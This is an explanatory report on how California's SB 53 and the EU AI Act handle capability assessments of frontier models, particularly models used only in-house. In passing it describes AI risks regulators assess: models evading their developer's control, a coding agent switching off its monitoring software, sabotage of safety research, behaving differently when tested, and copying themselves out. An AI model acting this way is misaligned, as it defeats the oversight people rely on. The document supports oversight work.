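# Reporting internal AI capability assessments to regulators under California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act

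## What are these reporting duties, and why do they cover models used only inside a company?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act both require the largest AI developers to assess whether their most capable models could cause severe harm, and to report some of their findings to a government body. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The AI Act is much broader and also covers recruitment software and medical devices, among other things. Only one part of it concerns general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that part since August 2026.

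California requires large developers to tell the state about risks from models that only their own staff use, whereas product regulation usually begins when a product reaches a customer. The duty starts earlier because of how companies build, test and use these models.

### Frontier models and how developers test them

A foundation model is an AI system trained with large amounts of data and computing power that can serve many purposes, from writing software to answering medical questions. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in that loose sense, but companies need to know whether the law applies to them, so both laws set thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations,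 including later fine-tuning. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Because the European threshold is a tenth of California's, some models fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

The number of operations used to train a model is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. As Bommasani and colleagues note, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling, and developers now make models considerably more capable by letting them compute for longer on each problem after training, which the count doesn't include.

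A capability assessment tests what a model can do and compares the results with a danger threshold. The developer picks a kind of harm, such as a cyberattack, decides what level of ability would make that harm realistic, and gives the model tasks that stand in for the ability. In 2025, for example, Google assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro against a "critical capability level" for cyberattacks, which it defined as the ability to cut the cost of a high-impact attack roughly tenfold. The model fell short of that level but reached a lower warning threshold, and Google thought a revised version might reach the critical level within months.

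Crossing a threshold is supposed to change what the company does next. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By early September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach its "critical" threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that this led to a broad release with the model's strongest cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

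Some assessments concern AI research capability, meaning a model's ability to do the work of developing AI systems. OpenAI's published safety document for its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex includes tests of this kind in a section headed "AI Self-Improvement". Among them are MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, and PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce published AI research.

These assessments involve a lot of judgement. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described evaluation methods as "nascent and ad hoc", with no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what a person could do alone. They also cited evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a test may understate the harm a model could do in ordinary use. A regulator who receives only an assessment's conclusion has little idea how reliable it is.

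### Models at work inside the company

Staff at an AI company use a frontier model before anyone outside can, and some models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report describing an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios, the company's staff used Model 2 and another model, Mythos 5, "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out on its own). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that training exploratory models it does not intend to release is part of its standard research process.

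*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November, staff at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. These anonymous accounts can't establish how large the gap is, but there is public evidence that it exists, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

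If companies do withhold models they consider too dangerous to sell, a reporting duty that begins at release would not cover those models. Models used only in-house can also do harm. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Another concern is specific to AI companies, whose staff use in-house models mostly to build the next ones. If models take over more of that work, progress could become too fast for the people meant to supervise it, and no customer or official could see the change happening. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop their successors with little or no human help.

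The two companies have published figures on how far this has gone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often its coding agents finish a research task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

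OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may reflect different tasks as well as better models. The rise could overstate the gain in ability, or understate it if researchers now delegate harder work.

Anthropic measured the share of its research and development that its model Claude "leads", which was about 26% in August 2026, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the step below full autonomy, where Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. Six months earlier, Claude led under 1% of the work. Claude worked at least as a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, and on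 none of it with full autonomy.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level of automation. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions its internal agents made in August, and that an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000 of them. A second system reviews actions afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week. The 50 or so most pressing go to a human reviewer.

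The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counts successes among the tasks its researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic estimates a share of all its research work. Neither figure measures how much faster research now moves, which a regulator worried about self-improvement would most want to know. The companies also chose what to measure and when to publish. The stated aim of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is to give the public, third parties and governments a better view of work they cannot otherwise see. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

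### The two laws side by side

SB 53 and the AI Act differ in whom they cover and in what reaches the regulator.

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large frontier developers: those with a model above 10^26 training operations and, with affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations; no revenue test |
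| Who receives the filing | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | The AI Office, a body within the European Commission |
| What is filed | A confidential summary of catastrophic-risk assessments from internal use; reports of critical safety incidents | Notice that a model meets the threshold; reports of serious incidents; technical documentation on request. Signatories of the voluntary Code of Practice also file a Safety and Security Model Report |
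| When the duty began | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025 |
| When enforcement began | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* explicitly covers internal use. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. Whenever it assesses the catastrophic risk from using its models internally, it must also send Cal OES a summary of that assessment. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of a kind listed in the law will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. During the bill's passage, legislators removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and required the confidential summary instead. The public can therefore read a company's framework but has no right to see its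 summaries of risk from internal use.

The AI Act has no equivalent sentence. Its duties apply to models that a provider places on the European market, so it is less clear whether the Act covers a model used only inside the company.

### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Among other things, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics thought technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. According to *California's SB 53*, by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), Newsom asked for an approach based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, a group of experts produced a report, and a slimmer bill followed in 2025 without many of the most contentious provisions.

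That report was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 and led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. It took no position on any particular bill. Its central idea is "trust but verify": developers know more about their models than anyone else, so policy should draw on their expertise and have them disclose what they know. Because they also have money at stake, someone independent should be able to confirm what they disclose. The report treats transparency as a means to accountability that is often not enough by itself.

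Bommasani and colleagues base the argument largely on history. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while telling the public that the science was unsettled. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming quite accurately while the company called such projections speculative. In both industries, the people with the best evidence had the strongest reason to play it down, and outsiders had no reliable way to find out. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have published safety frameworks and spoken in favour of transparency. The cases show that companies can withhold what they know for decades. It is more speculative to claim that outside assessors would have changed the outcome, and the report says only that independent assessment "could have" given policymakers better evidence.

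The report discusses internal use only briefly. It warns that keeping control of advanced models may be difficult during training and internal deployment, as well as after release, and it points to biosecurity, where rules govern laboratory research even if nothing ever leaves the laboratory. The comparison is apt in that an AI agent can break out of a test environment, much as a pathogen can escape from a laboratory. It is limited, however, because biosafety officers have long experience of what an accident looks like, whereas the report acknowledges that the effect of in-house AI on the pace of AI research was still highly uncertain in 2025.

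But detailed disclosure can expose trade secrets or help an attacker. Bommasani and colleagues accept that some information should go only to a limited audience, such as a government agency or a certified auditor. California's confidential summary is one example of this limited disclosure.

### Assessing, reporting and checking

A duty to assess requires the developer to run tests and judge the risk, but not necessarily to tell anyone outside the company the result. A duty to report requires the developer to give information to a regulator. The report will mislead if the tests were poor, even if the developer summarises them honestly, or if the developer summarises good tests selectively. A power to check lets the regulator verify whether the assessment is accurate and complete, for example by demanding the test records, questioning the staff who ran the tests, or testing the model directly.

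If Anthropic tested whether a model like its Model 2 could sabotage the company's safety research, that would be assessment. Sending California's government a few pages on the results would be reporting. Checking would mean that an official could compare those pages with the test logs and find out whether the company had left out other tests it ran.

People who have studied SB 53 disagree about how much checking it provides. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), finds "no systematic way to verify compliance" in the law and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of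 the state's Attorney General. Both groups have a stake in the answer, since several of the Carnegie authors worked on the 2025 report that inspired the law, and ARI was arguing against making SB 53 the national standard. Part of the disagreement is about whether the Attorney General's power to sue over a false statement counts as verification, since using it generally requires a reason to suspect the statement first. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", the outside testers on whom any routine checking would rely.

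The AI Act explicitly empowers the AI Office to demand documents and conduct its own model evaluations. Anthropic plans to invite independent evaluators from several organisations to work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

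## What must a developer tell California about internal use?

Two of the documents that SB 53 requires developers to publish or send deal with internal use: the public frontier AI framework and the confidential internal-use summary. In California's Business and Professions Code, section 22757.11 defines who and what the law covers, section 22757.12 lists the required documents, and section 22757.13 governs how Cal OES receives and protects them. The law has detailed rules on who may see the summary but almost none on what it must contain.

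### Who must file

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as signed into law, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so the law can apply before the model is finished. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a company can also exceed the threshold by continuing to train an older model.

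Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a framework and send summaries. The total includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A smaller frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents. It does not have to make regular filings about models it keeps in-house.

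The revenue test leaves a gap for internal use because it doesn't count investment. A company that spent billions of dollars from investors on a model and sold nothing would fall below the threshold, unless an affiliate had enough revenue. Outsiders would also know least about such a company's models. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to the test on broader grounds. According to the Assembly's floor analysis (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025), they argued that small companies can build models as risky as those of large ones and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

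California also keeps no register of the companies that SB 53 covers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts this with New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that requires developers to register. Cal OES can easily guess that the best-known developers should be filing, but may not know about a company that hasn't announced its model or training run.

The definitions may change. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited comments on them until June 2026, and the department must send the Legislature its recommendations by 1 January 2027. Among other things, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. The present thresholds stay in force unless the Legislature amends them.

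### What the public framework must cover

A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The law lists ten topics for the framework to cover, and two deal directly with internal use. Under item (a)(4), the developer describes how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Under item (a)(10), it describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, as a coding agent would if it switched off the software monitoring its actions.

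Under item (a)(4), the company should review the evidence and decide whether its safeguards are good enough before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. But as Kwon and Casper point out, the law does not define "extensively". If 50 researchers try a new model for a week, the company decides whether that is extensive. Item (a)(10) does not have this qualifier, so it also applies to light use.

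The law does not define "internal use" either. *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a post on the legal blog Inside Global Tech, suggested that the phrase might refer to updates or modifications to a model. That reading fits poorly with the rest of SB 53, which defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and, in item (a)(4), treats deployment and extensive internal use as alternatives. Internal use therefore most naturally means the developer's own use of a model, released or not.

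*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also reads the phrase broadly. It includes in-house versions of a released model that have stronger capabilities, wider access to company systems or weaker safety filters than the public version. Under SB 53, sharing a model with a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it, but it is unclear whether outside testers' work counts as internal use.

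The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what a developer has to consider. It covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment, but only for certain kinds of incident:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, where no human meaningfully oversees the model;
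- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

If an employee used an in-house model to attack a power grid and directed every step, the attack would appear to fall outside the definition because a person was supervising the model. The same attack by an agent acting alone would fall within it. Delaney and colleagues treat misuse by insiders as one of the two main dangers of internal models, alongside misbehaviour by the models themselves. One reason is that staff may have "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters companies add for the public.

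SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of this. A developer need only state whether it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and, if so, how, according to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency, advised by experts Newsom had convened, recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendation has not yet become law.

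A developer must comply with whatever its framework promises, so a vague promise creates much less of a legal duty than a precise one. This gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less. The main check on this is that a developer has to weaken its commitments in public. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

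### Models that the company never releases

The framework covers a developer's frontier models in general. Information about a particular model goes in the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer must also include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

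SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. It therefore does not require one for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plans to release, however much Anthropic relies on it. Anthropic chose to describe Model 2 in a public risk report. If it had not, the internal-use summary would have been the only regular filing through which California might have learned about the model's risks, since developers report critical safety incidents only after something has gone wrong.

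Even the summary does not have to identify a particular model. The law refers to internal use of the developer's "frontier models", in the plural, so a developer could arguably describe the risk from all its in-house models together.

The summary also matters for models that companies do release, because staff often use them for weeks or months beforehand. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. With a summary every three months, Cal OES would probably hear about a model during a six-month period of internal use. It could miss a six-week period, because a company that files just before its staff start using a model would not have to file again until after the public announcement.

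A company can also keep fine-tuning an internal model and connecting it to other tools between filings, with no release date to mark where one version ends and the next begins. Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 does not define which changes require a new disclosure between reporting periods. The developer's framework must explain when it considers a model modified enough to need a new transparency report, but the law has no equivalent requirement for internal-use summaries. A model could gain new permissions or abilities the day after a filing, and the company could wait until the next scheduled summary to report them.

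### What the summary has to contain

Under section 22757.12(d), a large frontier developer that makes "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models internally must send Cal OES a summary. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing.

The sentence does not require the developer to name the model, describe the tests, give the results or explain its safeguards. The Legislature listed required contents elsewhere in the same law. A transparency report must cover the results of assessments and the role of outside evaluators, and Cal OES's mechanism for incident reports must include the date, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. This contrast makes it harder to argue that 12(d) contains similar unwritten requirements.

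A company might send one page stating that it had assessed the risk of sabotage by its in-house models and found it low, or 20 pages that name each model and describe the tests, the failures and the remaining doubts. Both are summaries. There are some arguments for requiring more than the single page. A summary should ordinarily convey the main findings, SB 53 directs that its provisions "shall be liberally construed", and the law separately bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. None of these specifies how much detail is enough.

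The developer also does not have to send Cal OES the assessment itself. It sends its own summary of the evidence, without the test records or the full analysis. If a model failed three of 40 tests, the developer might list the failures in the summary or report only that the model performed acceptably overall.

Because 12(d) covers "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, a company whose teams have made several must summarise all of them, not just the most reassuring one. But a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, because 12(d) does not itself require one.

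The duty to assess internal-use risk comes through the developer's framework. Item (a)(10) requires the developer to describe how it assesses that risk, and the developer must then do what it described. If it commits to an assessment before every extensive internal use, it should assess each new in-house model and then submit a summary. If it commits to an assessment only when a model crosses a capability threshold it has set, staff could use a model below that threshold without any assessment, and Cal OES would receive no information about it. A framework with no internal-use assessment would be difficult to defend under item (a)(10), but the law lets the developer decide how often and how thoroughly to assess.

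What a company must report also depends on what counts as an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company may test whether a model can find software flaws without judging whether staff use of the model could cause a billion-dollar cyberattack. Only that judgement is clearly an assessment of catastrophic risk, so on a narrow reading, the summary would omit many of the company's capability results.

Delaney and colleagues describe SB 53 as requiring "internal use risk reports" that set out a developer's safeguards and the remaining risks, but 12(d) mentions neither. They acknowledge that developers have wide discretion over the contents, and they propose a common standard that deliberately exceeds the legal minimum. Under it, a company would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would use the report to argue that this use was safe.

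The report would cover means, motive and opportunity for each of the two dangers, misbehaving models and malicious insiders. For misbehaving models, a company would report how capable the model is at software engineering and AI research, how it behaved in "honeypot" tests that tempt it to break rules when it appears to be unobserved, and what permissions and monitoring it has in daily use. For insiders, the company would report how much more the internal model helps a would-be attacker than public models do, how it vets staff, and how many people have each level of access. SB 53 permits but does not require a summary like this, which would let an official ask specific questions.

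The developer also has considerable control over timing. It can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable" one by informing Cal OES in writing, and the law does not require Cal OES to approve the change. *What Is California's AI Safety Law?*, published by Brookings, argues that quarterly summaries, yearly framework updates and incident reports create "a continuous feedback loop" with regulators. The summaries do give the state regular information, but feedback also requires a response. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but does not require it to review the summaries.

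### Who can read it

Cal OES must limit access to reports on internal use to "personnel with a specific need to know the information" and protect the reports from unauthorised access. The California Public Records Act, which lets people request documents from state agencies, does not apply to the summaries. The Legislature's stated reason is that disclosure might endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident.

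The confidentiality rules may also keep internal-use summaries from other parts of government. SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES and the Attorney General share critical safety incident reports and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the clause does not mention internal-use summaries. It does not forbid Cal OES to share them either, and an official elsewhere might qualify as someone with a need to know. Still, the omission and the strict access rule together give Cal OES good reason not to share them. If a summary described a model with an alarming ability to attack computer networks, SB 53 would not expressly authorize Cal OES to forward it to a federal agency with more expertise.

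From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly public report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require the report to include similar information about internal-use summaries, or even the number of companies that sent one. Legislators could therefore receive the report every year without learning whether the duty to file was working.

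These rules restrict the state, so a company can still publish its own findings. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers base public reports on the confidential ones and redact what is sensitive. This would take little extra effort, since they would already have done most of the work, but SB 53 does not require it.

### How the Legislature narrowed the duty in 2025

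An earlier version of SB 53 would have made much of this information public. The bill originally dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025 its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments to turn it into a transparency law based on the Governor's expert report, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

A July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), describes the expanded bill. A developer would have had to describe "in specific detail" how it tested for internal-use risk and state in days how often it would report. It would then have had to publish the assessments themselves on its website, with redactions where necessary. The committee added yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. These would have started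 in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

On 5 September the Assembly amended the bill again and removed much of this. The committee's September analysis attributes the changes to "opposition concerns", without matching particular changes to particular opponents. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology companies had lobbied to weaken the bill. The changes most relevant to internal use were these:

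| | Bill as the committee passed it, July 2025 | Law as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer discloses | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, with redactions | A summary of any such assessment |
| Who receives it | The public | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Schedule | Stated in days in the published protocol | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule communicated to Cal OES |
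| Models covered | All foundation models of a covered developer | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Third-party audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The legislators also narrowed the list of relevant harms. The July text covered a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have included an attack directed by an employee. The final text covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. However, the legislators lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50, which made the law stricter in that respect.

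The business groups still objected. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's floor analysis, they called the three-month schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries from Cal OES. They cited a passage from the Governor's expert report that urges care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities, but the same passage accepts that developers can make general details about risks public without undermining security. The passage is a good argument for redacting an assessment but a weaker one for keeping the whole document secret. Anthropic supported the amended bill, including the confidential summaries, and wrote that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed.

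The July text would have let anyone read the assessment with the sensitive parts removed, whereas Cal OES now receives only a confidential summary. Confidentiality alone might have given the state better information than publication, because a company can tell an agency things that it would redact from a public document, but the Legislature also shortened the filing. The business groups could argue that a summary is safer because Cal OES cannot leak information it does not have. That argument has some force for details such as an unpatched security flaw, but less for a company's reasoning about whether its safeguards are adequate.

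The final law also dropped a smaller safeguard for internal-use reports. Under the July text, a developer that redacted such a report would have had to describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years. That rule now covers only documents that a developer publishes. A developer does not have to disclose that it left something out of a confidential summary, and SB 53 does not specifically require it to keep the underlying assessment.

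### Filing with Cal OES

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a secure online portal where developers file both critical safety incident reports and internal-use summaries. The portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES. A developer that wants a schedule other than every three months must also tell Cal OES in writing.

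Cal OES's public page about the portal reproduces the text of 12(d) and repeats the Legislature's finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary. The page provides no template for the summaries and no guidance on their length or contents. Without a common format, officials may struggle to compare different companies' filings or to notice when a company stops reporting a test it used to include.

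Cal OES could publish voluntary guidance to fix this, but SB 53 expressly lets it make regulations only to recognize federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's. Staffing may also limit what it does with the summaries. Before the law passed, the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that Cal OES's work under the bill might cost in the low millions of dollars a year, depending on how many people it needed. That estimate covered receiving the summaries, reviewing incident reports and writing the yearly report.

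Cal OES gives no figures on its public page for how many summaries it has received or which companies sent them.

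## Does the EU AI Act reach a model that has not been released?

Under the AI Act, a company that plans to sell a model in the EU has duties before it releases the model. Lawyers disagree about whether the company has any duties for a model it never sells, because several provisions support different answers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what those provisions mean.

### The duties for a model with systemic risk

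The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets out the duties in Articles 51 to 55. Under Article 51, the threshold of 10^25 training operations only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The company responsible for the model, which the Act calls its provider, then has the following duties:

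| Article | What the provider must do | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it | The notification |
| 53 | Keep technical documentation up to date, including test results | The documentation, if it asks |
| 54 | Appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market, if the company is based elsewhere | Documents from the representative, if it asks |
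| 55 | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No regular filing |
| 55 | Track serious incidents | A report without undue delay |
| 55 | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack | No regular filing |

Article 53 also requires a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data, and information for companies that build products on the model.

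A company's first step under the Act is to notify the European Commission. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that companies allocate computing power before training starts, so they can estimate the total they will use. A company whose estimate exceeds the threshold should notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training has not begun. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the company calculated it. The AI Office may therefore learn of a model months before it exists, but the notification does not cover what the model can do.

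The Commission learns more if the company argues that its model is not among the most advanced, because the company must then support the argument with information about the model's capabilities, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, since safeguards reduce a risk without removing it.

Annex XI lists what the technical documentation must contain. For every general-purpose model, this includes the architecture, training methods and data, computing power and energy used. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also describe in detail its evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, metrics and method for identifying the model's limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe its adversarial testing and any fine-tuning.

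Annex XI is much more specific about test results than SB 53 is about the internal-use summary. But the provider keeps the Annex XI documentation until the AI Office requests it, whereas developers send California the summary on a schedule. The Commission says it expects providers of models with systemic risk to report proactively, and signatories of the Code of Practice promise to. Annex XI is also written for released models. It requires the release date and methods of distribution, but has no item on how the developer's own staff use the model.

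### The provisions that conflict

Under Article 3, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges. A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the market. On a plain reading, a company that keeps a model to itself is not a provider of that model and has none of the duties in the table.

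Two exclusions support the reading that the Act does not reach an unreleased model. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of a general-purpose AI model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market.

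Other provisions suggest that duties start before release. Article 52 requires providers to give notice of a model that *will* meet the threshold. Article 55 requires them to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training that gives it its general abilities, and includes everything the same company later does to the model. The company must assess systemic risk throughout that lifecycle.

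Recital 97 is the passage that deals most directly with in-house use. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret its articles but which cannot override them. This one contains four statements that are hard to reconcile:

- The duties for models should apply once a model is on the market.
- If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.
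- The duties should not apply to a company's own model when it uses the model for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The last statement directly follows the exemption for internal processes. It could mean that the exemption is unavailable for the most capable models. It could also mean only that these models get no special leniency once the Act applies to them, since the word "relevant" doesn't specify which obligations they must meet.

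The Commission's guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The AI Office has been sending developers formal requests for information since 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### A model used in-house for months and then sold in the EU

If a company today used a model above the threshold in-house for six months before selling it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the Act would clearly apply by launch day. The company would need its evaluations, risk assessment and documentation in place by then.

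The company should also have notified the European Commission much earlier. When the duties took effect in August 2025, the Commission expected notice from companies that were training a model, or planning to, "with a view to placing" it on the market. According to a legal analysis on Lexis+, the Commission also accepts in a separate question-and-answer paper that some duties relate to the development stage, despite the research exclusion.

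It is less clear whether the duties to assess risk, report incidents and protect the model apply during the six months of in-house use. There are three views of when they begin:

- **At the start of pre-training.** This follows from the Commission's lifecycle reading.
- **When staff start using the model.** Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that Article 2(8) covers only the work that comes before any deployment, including deployment inside the company.
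- **On release.** This is the most literal reading of Recital 97's statement that the duties apply once a model is on the market.

Suppose that in the third month someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including the theft of weights and cases where a model copies itself out of the company's control. The company would have to report the theft without undue delay under either of the first two views, but under the third it would have no such duty until it released the model.

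The wording of Article 2(8) is a problem for the Commission's view, because pre-training is a development activity on almost any definition. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, states in its online summary of his memorandum that both pre-training and later training fall outside the Act. In the memorandum, Pistillo more cautiously says that the exclusion might cover all or only some of these stages. But the literal view also has a problem, because a duty to give notice before a model meets the threshold would make little sense if no duty could apply before release. Pistillo's view avoids both problems for the months of in-house use, because staff who rely on a model for their daily work are no longer just developing it.

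A company might also train a model for sale and then decide it is too dangerous to release. Neither the Act nor the guidelines explain whether the duties end when the company abandons its plan to sell the model. The AI Office would at least know from the notification that the model existed.

### A model never sold that helps build one that is

Whether the Act covers an in-house model like Anthropic's Model 2 may depend on how it contributes to the products that the company sells.

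The case for coverage is strongest when the product is a later version of the in-house model. The Commission treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the company fine-tunes its in-house model and sells the result, the in-house version is an earlier stage of a model on the market. But the Commission lists distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, among the techniques that make it hard to tell whether two models are distinct.

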